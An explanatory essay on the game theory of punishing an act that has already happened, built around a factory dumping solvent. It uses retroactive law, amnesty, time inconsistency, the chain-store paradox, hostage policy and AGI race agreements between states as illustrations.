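Once the agent has acted, it can hold on or give way, and what it has already gained or lost is the same in both cases. Slantchev shows how much can depend on how the agent compares these two options. In one of his games, a challenger decides whether to escalate a crisis, a defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then decides whether to attack or back down. Backing down gives the challenger −10. A weak challenger would get −12 from attacking, so it would back down. It foresees this and never escalates. A tough challenger would get −1 from attacking, so it would attack. The defender therefore yields, since it would lose 10 by yielding and 15 in a war.

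For an agent that has already acted, four quantities matter:

- *g*, the remaining gain, which the agent keeps only if it holds on
- *c*, the cost of reversal, which it bears only if it gives way
- *H*, the penalty for holding on
- *W*, the penalty for giving way

Holding on is worth *g* − *H*, and giving way is worth −*c* − *W*. The agent gives way if the second is larger, which rearranges to:

*H* − *W* > *g* + *c*

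The penalty for holding on has to exceed the penalty for giving way by more than what the agent still gains by holding on plus the burden of reversing the act. The absolute size of either penalty doesn't matter.

The factory saved 4 in March by skipping proper disposal. By June, a quarter of the solvent can't be recovered, so 1 of that saving is permanent. The remaining gain is 3, which the factory loses if it recovers the rest of the solvent, because it then has to pay for disposal. Pumping the solvent out costs another 1. Recovery therefore costs the factory 4 in total, so the penalty for leaving the solvent must exceed the penalty for recovering it by more than 4.

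| Penalties announced in June | Leaves the solvent | Pumps it out | What the factory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | Leaves it |
| 6 in either case | −3 | −7 | Leaves it |
| 6 for leaving it, none for pumping | −3 | −1 | Pumps it out |
| 6 for leaving it, 1 for pumping | −3 | −2 | Pumps it out |
| 6 for leaving it, 2 for pumping | −3 | −3 | Either |
| 6 for leaving it, 3 for pumping | −3 | −4 | Leaves it |

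If the factory faces a penalty of 6 whether or not it removes the solvent, leaving the solvent is still better for it by 4, the same as with no penalty. The council has hurt the factory without giving it a reason to remove the solvent.

If possession doubles the weight the managers give to the remaining 3, as it did with the mugs, the difference has to exceed 7. The permit is worth only 6 to them, so the council couldn't compel a clean-up even with a perfectly credible threat. It would have to pay for part of the pumping or do the work itself.

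Doubts about the promise weaken the rule just as much as doubts about the threat. Suppose the managers think there is a 90 per cent chance of losing the permit if they leave the solvent, but also a 30 per cent chance of losing it if they pump it out. The expected penalties are 5.4 and 1.8, and the difference of 3.6 is too small to make them pump it out. Even if the threat were certain, a one-in-three chance that the council would break its promise would be enough to make the offer fail.

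In the base game the promise is easy to believe, because the town would lose 2 by breaking it. With a real council, angry voters may insist on breaking it. The threat still needs precommitment, as it did before the dumping. A commitment made in June is too late to deter the dumping, but it can still influence the clean-up.

The Suez crisis of 1956 allows a comparison of two penalties imposed after an act had been carried out. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, describes Egypt's nationalization of the canal as a fait accompli that was neither gradual nor coercive. Britain, France and Israel invaded to reverse it, but Egypt kept the canal. The United States then refused to support the falling pound while British troops stayed in Egypt, and help arrived after Britain had agreed to withdraw them. The American pressure worked partly because Britain could end it by leaving.

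### Punishing March uses up the threat

The council's by-law withdraws the factory's permit because of the March dumping and allows no exceptions. The factory can no longer change the dumping, so it loses all 6 it has at stake whether or not it spends 4 on the riverbed (the row with 6 in either case). It therefore won't spend the 4.

A smaller retroactive penalty can cause the same problem. If the council takes 2 for March whatever happens next, it has 4 left to threaten, but it needs more than 4 to compel a clean-up. Any retroactive penalty of 2 or more therefore leaves it with too little. If the council takes 1, it has 5 left, which is enough.

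The choice can leave the town worse off. Suppose the clean-up would repair 6 of the 10 units of harm. The town ends at −12 if it closes the factory for March, at −10 if it does nothing, and at −4 if it threatens the permit and the factory pumps out the solvent. By precommitting to the retroactive rule, the council has bound itself to the worst of these results. The clause against exceptions, which was supposed to make the threat credible, prevents the council from choosing a better result.

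Suppose the by-law gives the factory until December to close. If the managers also dump the September tank, they save another 4 and lose nothing beyond the 6 they have already lost, because the permit is already gone. Closing the factory at once would prevent the second dumping by stopping operations, not by deterring the managers.

Even a purely forward-looking rule can run into this. Suppose the council demands a clean-up by August and no dumping in September, and threatens to withdraw the factory's permit for either breach. If it withdraws the permit only in December, a factory that defies both demands ends up 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 better off than one that obeys both. If it withdraws the permit in August, a factory that refuses to clean up gains 4, loses 6, and closes before the tank is full. The factory therefore cleans up, and it still has a permit to lose in September. Whether one permit is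 enough to enforce both demands can therefore depend on when the council would withdraw it.

### Marginal deterrence

The economist George Stigler discussed the general problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). He argued against setting the maximum penalty for every offence, even if heavier penalties deter more, because offenders also choose between offences. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, as it is for murder, someone who has committed the assault faces no further penalty for killing the witness. Stigler used the term "marginal deterrence" for both the extra penalty for the worse offence and its effect.

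Montesquieu described the idea in 1748, before it had a name. He claimed that robbers in Russia always murdered their victims because robbery and murder carried the same punishment, while robbers in China did not because the law there punished murder more severely. He relied on travellers' reports, so his claim is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Better evidence comes from California, where a 1994 law imposed a sentence of 25 years to life for almost any third felony if the first two had been serious. In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008), Radha Iyengar estimated that people who risked this sentence committed 28 per cent fewer crimes, so the penalty did deter. But their crimes were 9 percentage points more likely to be violent, which fits a law that punished lesser and graver felonies nearly alike.

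The drawback of marginal deterrence is that the rule-maker must punish the lesser offence more lightly. For example, a firm with a permit worth 6 might save 4 by dumping one tank of solvent and 7 by dumping two. If either offence means losing the permit, dumping one tank leaves the firm 2 worse off and dumping two leaves it 1 better off, so it dumps two. If the council lowers the penalty for one tank to 2, dumping one leaves the firm 2 better off and dumping two still leaves it 1 better off, so it dumps one. The lighter penalty keeps one tank of solvent out of the river, but it also gives a firm that could only have dumped one tank a reason to do it.

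Leaving the solvent in the riverbed is a worse offence than dumping it and then cleaning up. A rule that penalizes both equally does not deter someone who has dumped the solvent from leaving it there, just as a law that hangs robbers and murderers alike does not deter a robber from killing. Unlike that law, a retroactive rule creates this problem after the first offence, when the offender has only to decide whether to commit the worse one.

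### The case for amnesty, and the case against

An amnesty sets *W*, the penalty for giving way, at zero, so the agent can be threatened with the loss of its whole stake if it holds on. The argument for amnesties in civil wars and dictatorships follows the same logic, since a ruler who will go to prison whether or not he resigns has little reason to resign.

Haiti's experience suggests that an amnesty must be combined with a threat to work. General Raoul Cédras and other officers overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. In July 1993 Cédras signed an agreement that offered an amnesty and provided for Aristide's return. In October an American ship carrying troops to help implement the agreement turned back from Port-au-Prince when it met an armed crowd, and the officers stayed in power. In September 1994 former President Jimmy Carter offered similar terms while American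 paratroopers were already in the air. The officers accepted, and Cédras left for Panama the next month. Nearly another year of sanctions had also weakened the regime, so the invasion force may not fully explain why they accepted.

Daniel Krcmaric offers broader evidence in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), which compares rulers responsible for mass atrocities with other rulers. Before 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. After that, the rulers responsible for atrocities were about one-sixth as likely as the others to go into exile, because it was no longer a safe alternative to staying in power. Promises of asylum have also become harder to believe. Nigeria gave the Liberian president Charles Taylor asylum in 2003 but handed him over for trial in 2006.

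The objection is that an agent who expects an amnesty has less reason to hold back in the first place. Krcmaric's *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) argues that the prospect of prosecution discourages rulers from committing atrocities but also discourages guilty rulers from leaving. Whether an amnesty is worthwhile then depends on how many future rulers it would tempt to commit atrocities compared with how many present ones it would persuade to leave, and we can't determine this from the data for any particular case.

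In the river case, the council can avoid part of the dilemma. Suppose the managers know in March that in June the council will demand a clean-up and forgive any firm that complies. If they dump and then comply, they save 4, pay 3 for disposal after all, and pay 1 for pumping. They end at 0, the same as if they had never dumped, so the amnesty gives them no reason not to dump. Adding a penalty of 1 for firms that comply takes them to −1, which is enough to deter them. The penalty for refusing is still 5 higher, which is enough to make them clean up if they dump anyway.

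The right penalty depends on how quickly the gain becomes permanent. If half the solvent had washed away by June, dumping and complying would leave the managers 1 ahead before any penalty, so *W* would have to be above 1 to deter the dumping. *W* would also have to be below 3 to compel them to recover the other half, because the remaining gain would have fallen to 2. Some penalty can always both deter and compel if the agent's stake exceeds its original gain (here, 6 against 4) and also exceeds the remaining gain plus the cost of reversal.

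All of this assumes the managers knew the terms in March. If nobody could have foreseen them, the penalty of 1 for a firm that cleans up comes too late to deter the dumping and makes the managers less willing to pump out the riverbed.

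## Work out whether the agent had reason to expect the penalty

The managers had no by-law to read in March, so only the expectation of a penalty could have deterred them. They would have had to believe that dumping was more than two-thirds likely to lose them the permit. Under the strict test used in standard game theory, they were justified in expecting the penalty if the council would be better off imposing it than letting the matter drop once the solvent was in the river.

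The council in the base game fails the test, because punishing leaves it 2 worse off and the game then ends. For a real council, the game usually continues, because the tank fills again or another factory is watching. Penalizing the factory for what it did in March may then help protect the river in September.

### A game with two opportunities

Suppose the agent has two chances to act, in March and in September, and nobody can make a rule before March. In June the rule-maker sees what the agent has done and may adopt a binding rule, which the agent reads before choosing again. As before, each act brings the agent 4 and lowers the rule-maker's payoff by 10. The penalty is now a temporary suspension of the permit for each act the rule covers. Each suspension lowers the agent's payoff by 6 and the rule-maker's by 2. Unlike a permanent withdrawal, a suspension for the March act leaves the agent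 with a permit that the rule-maker can threaten to suspend again for a September act.

If the agent acts in March, the rule-maker has up to three options in June.

| Rule adopted in June | Agent's choice in September | Agent's total | Rule-maker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acts again | 4 + 4 = 8 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Forward-looking, exempting March | Refrains | 4 | −10 |
| General, covering March and September | Refrains | 4 − 6 = −2 | −10 − 2 = −12 |

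A rule-maker that can exempt March will do so, since −10 is better than −12 or −20. The agent works this out before March. If it refrains in March, the rule-maker still adopts a rule but never has to use it, and the agent ends at 0. The agent therefore acts once, in March, and then stops, which leaves it at 4.

Suppose the rule-maker can't exempt March and has to choose between a general rule and no rule. Punishing the March act lowers the rule-maker's payoff by 2, but the same rule prevents a loss of 10 in September, so the rule-maker adopts it. An agent that foresees this compares −2 for acting in March with 0 for refraining. It never acts, so the rule-maker punishes nobody and ends with a payoff of 0.

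The rule-maker does better with fewer options, like the army that burns its bridges. Here the bridge is the power to exempt March.

Losing the power to exempt March can also hurt the rule-maker. If a suspension lowered the rule-maker's payoff by 11 instead of 2, it would end at −21 with a general rule and −20 with no rule. It would therefore adopt no rule, and the agent would act twice. If the rule-maker could exempt March, it would end at −10.

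The result also depends on how likely the agent is to get a second opportunity in September. The rule-maker's expected saving from the general rule is 10 multiplied by that chance, so the rule is worth adopting only if the chance exceeds 20 per cent. If the factory is about to move abroad, its managers have no reason to expect a rule unless it would deter other potential offenders. Deterring a tannery from dumping its own tank, for example, would save the council the same 10.

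Courts come closer than councils to having only general rules. A judge usually settles a new point of law by deciding a dispute about something that has already happened, and the ruling binds the parties to that dispute as well as later parties. A legislature, however, can write a starting date into its law. The council could have done that in June, so on this reasoning the managers should have expected a by-law that spared them. To argue otherwise, one would need evidence that something made an exemption difficult, such as a promise to voters or a legal duty to treat all firms alike.

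### The same problem with the signs reversed

Economists know the two-opportunity problem best from cases where the government wants people to act but they hold back because they expect a later rule. The standard example is the capital levy, a tax on wealth that people have already accumulated.

Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) works through a version with two periods. People decide how much to save in the first period and how much to work in the second. The government needs a fixed revenue and can tax both capital and labour. If it can fix the tax rates before people save, it should set them so that

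*ε*<sub>K</sub> · *θ* / (1 − *θ*) = *ε*<sub>L</sub> · *τ* / (1 − *τ*)

where *θ* is the tax rate on capital, *τ* is the rate on labour, and each *ε* measures how strongly people cut back when the tax leaves them less. The formula puts the lower rate on whatever shrinks more easily. If saving is twice as responsive as work, for example, a labour tax of 40 per cent goes with a capital tax of 25 per cent.

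If the government sets the rates only in the second period, the savings have already been made and can't shrink, so *ε*<sub>K</sub> is zero. The best policy is then to take all the capital before taxing labour any further. People who foresee a 100 per cent tax save nothing, so the government collects nothing from capital and has to raise all its revenue from labour. This leaves everyone worse off than if the government had been able to commit to its rates in advance.

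Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a far-sighted government that wants what its citizens want can still end up with a worse result by choosing the best policy at every date. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if a government that was right to adopt it would later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

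Kydland and Prescott applied this to the oil industry of the 1970s. Some politicians wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits and pointed out that the tax could not affect past decisions. Kydland and Prescott agreed that it could not, but argued that companies that expected such taxes would invest less in new wells, so the country would have less oil later.

Stanley Fischer analysed the taxation of capital and labour in this way in 1980. Tesfatsion (1986) notes in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* that the inconsistency disappears in Fischer's framework if the government uses only taxes that don't distort anyone's choices. The problem with a levy comes entirely from how people act when they expect it.

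A levy brings in money, so a government that has the chance to impose one wants to, and savers have good reason to expect it. Unlike a levy, closing the factory costs the town money, so the managers have good reason to expect leniency. If the council could instead impose a fine that left the town 1 better off after legal fees, it would end at −9 by fining and −10 by relenting. The managers could then have predicted the fine in March without any by-law, provided the law already allowed it.

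But a council that profits from fines has a motive to fine firms that dumped nothing. If the managers expect to pay 6 in either case, they get −2 from dumping and −6 from proper disposal, so they dump. A profitable penalty therefore makes the threat credible but the promise not to fine compliant firms hard to believe. Savers facing a capital levy are in the same position, because they can avoid it only by having no savings.

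In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it could achieve this by refusing to build levees. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the money. People expect the levees, so they build. The government's refusal has the same weakness as the threat in the base game.

Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules of economic policy might take effect only after two years, which would protect savers and investors from being surprised by a government. The same delay for a by-law against dumping solvent would protect a factory that dumped before anybody had thought of the by-law, but it would also let the factory keep dumping for two more years.

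Capital levies have been rarer than the theory suggests. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen found in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1990) that they usually failed because owners had time to resist or move their wealth abroad while parliaments argued. Japan's levy after the Second World War, adopted under American occupation, was an exception. Eichengreen also showed that a levy need not discourage saving if everyone understands that it will come only in a particular kind of emergency, one that the government can't cause and outsiders can verify, but few governments could promise that convincingly.

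### Laws that reach back

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether people should have to fear retroactive rules. Louis Kaplow argued for such rules in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), comparing a change in the law to a change in the market. Firms know that nobody will compensate them if their products go out of fashion, so they think about fashion before they build. A firm that expects the government to exempt old conduct from new rules has no reason to think about what those rules might be.

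Suppose that in March nobody knows whether the factory's solvent is harmful. Disposal would cost $4 million, and dumping would cause $10 million of damage if the solvent is harmful. If the chance of harm is 50 per cent, the expected damage is $5 million, so the managers ought to pay for disposal. They will do so if they expect a later law to charge them for whatever damage the solvent turns out to have caused, but they will dump it if they expect the law to exempt dumping done in March. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the expected damage is only $2 million, so managers who expect to pay for it will dump the solvent, and on these figures they should. A council that banned dumping in March would have needed to know the odds itself.

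Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) makes a case for exempting some existing equipment from new standards. An old factory may have a filter that met the old standard. If a better filter prevents damage worth 3 and costs 2 in a new factory, but costs 5 in the old one because workers have to tear out the existing pipes, then only new factories should install it. The exemption is for equipment still in use, so it doesn't directly apply to solvent that has washed out to sea.

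Kaplow's argument assumes that later rules will penalize people according to the harm they caused. Kydland and Prescott's capital levy falls on capital that has already been invested, whether or not the investment caused harm. An agent that expects a harm-based rule will be careful, while one that expects a levy will avoid investing. Which rule an agent has reason to expect depends on the government it faces, and a government that can make one kind of retroactive rule can generally make the other.

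Most legal systems deal with the danger by banning retroactive punishment in criminal law. The United States Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws, which make an act criminal, or increase the punishment for it, after someone has done it. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court confined the ban to criminal matters. In terms of the two-opportunity game, the ban forces legislators to exempt the first act. This reassures people who have done nothing illegal, but it also means that anyone who finds a harmful act the law has overlooked can expect no punishment for the first one.

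Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans retroactive criminal punishment, but how the ban applies depends partly on what the agent could expect. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the cases of two British men convicted of raping or trying to rape their wives. When one of them acted, in 1989, English law still generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The court upheld the convictions because English courts had been cutting back the husband's immunity case by case, and its abolition had become reasonably foreseeable. In effect, the court asked whether the agent had reason to expect the penalty, and it judged this by the direction of earlier decisions.

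Withdrawing a permit would usually count as a civil measure, so the ban would probably not protect the factory. The best-known civil law of this kind is the American Superfund Act of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste they disposed of before that year, even if the disposal was legal at the time.

There is good evidence that companies respond to Superfund liability. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for sites that their subsidiaries had polluted. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries' plants rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to other plants. The increase came from lower investment in reducing pollution rather than higher production.

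Liability for old waste can also have the effect of a capital levy. Hilary Sigman's *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (2010) compared American cities under different state laws. Where any one responsible party might have to pay the full cleanup cost, industrial land in central cities was cheaper and more of it was vacant, because buyers avoided land that could make them liable for other people's waste.

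Superfund's retroactive part could have deterred companies from dumping in the 1960s only if they foresaw a law like it, and neither study can show whether they dumped less for that reason. A company that releases an unregulated chemical today has more reason to expect retroactive liability, because it knows that Superfund exists. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency brought two of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS under the law, and companies became liable for releases from decades before.

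### The chain-store paradox

In the two-opportunity game, the rule-maker could bind itself in June. A council that can never bind itself has to decide each case as it comes, but it might still punish one factory to deter the next. Ordinary experience suggests that this works, but backward induction implies that it can't, however many factories are waiting.

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) illustrates the conflict with a company that has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If he opens, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

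In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter. It shares the market because sharing gives it a payoff of 2, compared with 0 for fighting. The competitor foresees this and opens, since its payoff is 2 if they share the market and 1 if it stays out.

In the nineteenth town, the chain knows that the twentieth competitor will open whatever the chain does now. A price war would gain the chain nothing later, so it shares the market again. The nineteenth competitor therefore opens too.

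The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors open, the chain never fights, and it collects 2 × 20 = 40.

If one price war scared off the other 19 competitors, the chain would collect 0 + 19 × 5 = 95. It could earn nothing fighting the first 11 and still come out ahead if the other 9 stayed away, because 9 × 5 = 45. Selten thought that a sensible chain would fight in the early towns and share the market only near the end. He accepted the induction as logically valid but would not have followed it himself, and he wrote that he had met nobody who would. He concluded that explaining people's behavior would require a theory of limited rationality.

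Rosenthal proposed a simpler remedy in 1981, in which each player assigns a probability to every later choice in the game and reasons backwards from those probabilities, instead of assuming that everyone will play the equilibrium. A competitor who thinks there is a real chance of a price war may stay out, and a chain that knows this may start one. In the river case, this means asking how likely the managers thought a penalty was. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish where their estimate should have come from.

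### A small chance that the rule-maker is committed

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the players rational and added a small doubt about the chain's payoffs, so that competitors think it may like to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early competitors, because each price war makes the others less sure what kind of chain they are facing. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same result at the same time.

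In the base game, two factories choose one after the other. The council may be ordinary, in which case punishing lowers its payoff by 2, or it may be committed to punishing every act. The managers of both factories believe there is a 50 per cent chance that it is committed.

A factory with no other factories after it would dump. Only a committed council would punish it, so its chance of a penalty is 50 per cent, which is too low to deter it.

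The calculation is different for the first factory. Suppose an ordinary council always let it off. Any penalty would then prove that the council was committed, and the second factory would refrain from dumping. An ordinary council could therefore gain 10 by giving up 2 to punish the first factory, so letting it off could not be the council's best choice. Now suppose an ordinary council always punished the first factory. The second factory would learn nothing from a penalty. It would still put the chance that the council was committed at 50 per cent and would dump, so the council would have given up 2 for no gain.

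In equilibrium, then, an ordinary council punishes some of the time. Here it does so half the time. A penalty raises the second factory's estimate that the council is committed to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

which makes that factory indifferent between dumping and refraining. It refrains one time in five, so the ordinary council expects to save 10 × 0.2 = 2 by punishing, exactly what it pays. The first factory faces a penalty with a probability of 75 per cent. Dumping is worth 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so it refrains.

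The second factory then dumps, because it has seen no penalty to learn from. The first factory held back only because another factory would act after it.

With more factories, a much smaller suspicion that the council is committed is enough to deter dumping. A factory refrains if the chance that the council is committed exceeds (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of factories still to choose, including itself. This threshold is 67 per cent for one factory, 44 per cent for two and about 0.8 per cent for twelve. If the managers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the council is committed, and 20 factories choose in turn, the first 9 refrain. The tenth dumps, and after that the outcome depends partly on chance. An ordinary council can expect a total of −110, compared with −200 if everyone were certain that it was ordinary.

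The council does not need to have punished anyone before to get this result. A first factory with at least eleven others after it can reason that even an ordinary council would want to look committed. Whether the managers had reason in March to expect the penalty therefore depended on how many other firms had something to dump, whether those firms would hear of a penalty, and whether anyone seriously thought the council might be committed. In a town with one factory and one tannery, the same result would have required a 44 per cent suspicion that the council was committed.

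This explanation calls for care because it relies on the small doubt being about a council that always punishes. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that small doubts of other kinds can support almost any pattern of behaviour in a game repeated often enough, so the theory can account for a reputation more easily than it can predict one. The explanation can also fail if the managers suspect that the council has a binding device, rather than a taste for punishing. If they sometimes misread whether it has used the device, the commitment can become useless for the reason Bagwell gave, and the paradox returns.

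### Reputation in the laboratory

Experiments support the general idea better than the exact equilibrium. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), had students play a lending game with the same structure. One borrower met a series of lenders, each of whom could see how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. Most borrowers would earn more in any single round by keeping the money, while a few would earn more by repaying.

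As the theory predicts, borrowers who stood to gain by cheating mostly repaid in the early rounds and cheated more often towards the end, and lenders became more cautious as the end approached. But lenders trusted borrowers more than the odds given by the experimenters justified. They behaved as if about 17 per cent of the borrowers with a motive to cheat would repay anyway, a belief the students had brought to the experiment themselves.

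Jack Neral and Jack Ochs ran a similar game in 1992 with different payoffs. They found the same broad pattern, but the change in payoffs did not shift behaviour as the equilibrium requires. Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested the chain-store game itself in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), giving some monopolists payoffs that made them prefer to fight. The monopolists who lost money by fighting still often fought early entrants.

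People therefore do punish to build a reputation, and others expect them to. This makes strict backward induction a poor guide to what real managers would have believed in the river case, because it implies that they should never expect a penalty that would hurt the council. The evidence doesn't justify precise figures such as nine factories out of twenty.

### Pledges never to pay for hostages

Governments that refuse to make concessions to kidnappers rely on this kind of reputation. By the time a government has to decide, the kidnappers have already acted, and paying may be the only way to save the hostage. Refusing protects people who haven't been kidnapped yet.

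In *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988), Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler argued that a pledge never to negotiate prevents hostage-taking only under demanding conditions. The kidnappers must believe the pledge completely, and they must gain nothing from an operation that ends in refusal. The government must also never face a loss from refusing so large that it would rather give in.

An example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose kidnappers gain 10 if the government pays and lose 2 if it refuses. They will take a hostage if they think the chance of payment is above one in six, so a pledge to refuse deters them only if they think the government is more than 83 per cent likely to keep it. If publicity makes even a refused kidnapping worth 1 to them, they will take hostages however firm the pledge is.

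A government may also hold out over one hostage but give in over another it values more. In 1985 and 1986 the United States, which had publicly refused to make concessions, secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free Americans held in Lebanon. The kidnappers released three hostages, but in September and October 1986 kidnappers in Beirut took three more Americans.

Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Sandler estimated the effect of concessions in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016). They sorted countries into three groups by how often they gave in and tracked the number of kidnappings over time. Depending on the group, kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more from 1978 to 2013.

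These figures show that kidnappers respond to what governments have done before. They are weaker evidence that one country's pledge protects its own citizens, because kidnappers often seize foreigners without knowing their nationality. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of the think tank New America, found no clear sign that American refusals to pay led to fewer kidnappings of Americans. It did find that jihadist groups freed about four in five hostages from continental Europe, where several governments are widely believed to pay, but only about one in four from the United States.

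An agent deciding whether to act learns more from the record of past payments than from the pledge. Likewise, if the council had a policy of strict enforcement but had let off three earlier polluters, the managers had little reason in March to expect a penalty.

### When the future is running out

Selten's induction starts from a town that the chain knows is the last. If there is always some chance of another case, there is no known last case to start from, and a rule-maker can keep up a reputation even if everybody knows that punishing hurts it. Suppose that all later agents refrain as long as the rule-maker has punished every act, and that they all act once it has left one unpunished. Punishing lowers its payoff by 2 now. If the chance of a further case after each one is *d*, relenting lowers its expected later payoff by 10*d*/(1 − *d*). Punishing is therefore worthwhile if *d* is at least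 one sixth. There is also an equilibrium in which agents expect the rule-maker to relent every time, and it does. If *d* is below one sixth, that is the only equilibrium.

The penalty also weakens as the agent has less time left to benefit from what it would lose. Suppose the factory's lease ends in a year and the permit is worth 0.5 a month until then. Withdrawing the permit today would cost the factory 6, which is more than the 4 it saves by dumping. With eight months left, the permit is worth exactly 4, and after that losing it would cost less than dumping saves, so the threat no longer deters the managers. If the council takes two months to discover the dumping and withdraw the permit, the threat stops working two months sooner.

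Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon study this problem between states in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). The states in their model are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret.

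As the states come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish a cheat, and detecting one becomes less useful. Fear of a catastrophe that would also hit the cheat still deters some cheating, but it doesn't deter a state from simply trying to reach AGI first. According to RAND, the only instruments that may still work at that stage are ones that make what a state gets after AGI depend on how it behaved before.

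Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that an agreement can stop being worthwhile even while both sides keep to it. In his model, a leading country and a follower pause AI development, but their stock of computer chips keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed work would therefore advance faster the later it started, and its rival would have less time to respond. In the worked example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and only 5.74 months two years later. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

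Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from holding even at the start. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario rather than measurements, so the example supports the direction of the effect but not the particular month.

The council could solve its version of the problem with a deposit. If the factory has to leave 5 with the town when it signs the lease, and gets the money back six months after moving out only if it has dumped nothing, the threat is as strong in the last week as in the first. RAND gives states similar advice and adds that they should set up such arrangements early, while ordinary penalties can still back them up. A factory with a month left on its lease has no reason to agree to a deposit.

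## Ask whether the agent could read the rule-maker's disposition

A council that holds no deposit and expects no later case gains nothing by punishing. Suppose the factory is about to switch to a process that needs no solvent, and no other firm on the river uses solvent. Subgame perfection then rules out a penalty for the March dumping.

The managers may still have had reason to expect punishment. They have dealt with these councillors for years, and some people punish anyone who wrongs them, even when doing so hurts themselves and does no good. The council could have had this disposition in March, and the managers may have been able to read it then, even though the by-law dates from June.

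### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Philosophers argued about this during the Cold War, when the penalty was nuclear retaliation. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The intention would very likely deter the attack, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people for gains far too small to justify it.

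Kavka argued that the country is right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. Most moral philosophers had assumed that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. That is plausible for ordinary intentions, which matter mainly because they lead to acts. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the country never has to decide whether to carry it out.

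A fully rational and moral leader can't form the intention to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka called this leader "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To protect the country she would have to corrupt herself, perhaps through a re-education programme that taught her to value revenge above innocent lives. By the same reasoning, a leader who is already vengeful might be wrong to reform.

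None of this helps a council that forms its intention in June, because by then nothing offsets the harm of carrying it out. The paradox arises only if the council had the disposition before the dumping.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, pointed out that the puzzle has a practical version as well as a moral one. In the practical version, forming the intention serves the rule-maker's ends but carrying it out does not. The base game has this form because punishing lowers the rule-maker's payoff from −10 to −12.

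David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to make a sincere threat, it is also rational to carry it out. His test, which Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, sets out, compares expected payoffs before the agent moves. Let *a* be the chance that the agent acts if there is no threat, and *b* the chance that it acts despite one. In the base game, the rule-maker can expect −12*b* if it threatens and −10*a* if it doesn't, so threatening is better if

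(*a* − *b*) / *a* > 1/6

The threat is worth making only if it cuts the chance of the act by more than a sixth. In the base game, the agent is certain to act if there is no threat, so even a threat that fails four times in five meets this condition. It raises the rule-maker's expected payoff from −10 to −9.6.

Lewis agreed that making the threat could be rational but denied that this settles whether to carry it out. He thought it could be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". Gauthier considered this inconsistent because he thought nobody could accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so he could approve of the first and condemn the second.

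Lewis also considered a better argument for Gauthier's side. An intention is partly a desire, so a rule-maker that gives itself the intention to punish must also give itself some desire to punish, which punishing then satisfies. Lewis answered that this makes punishing rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire conflicts with everything else the rule-maker wants.

Dworkin (1985) sided with Gauthier in *Nuclear Intentions*, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only when a precommitment guarantees the retaliation. If they are right, the calculation applies to a council that bound itself in January but not to one still free to choose in June.

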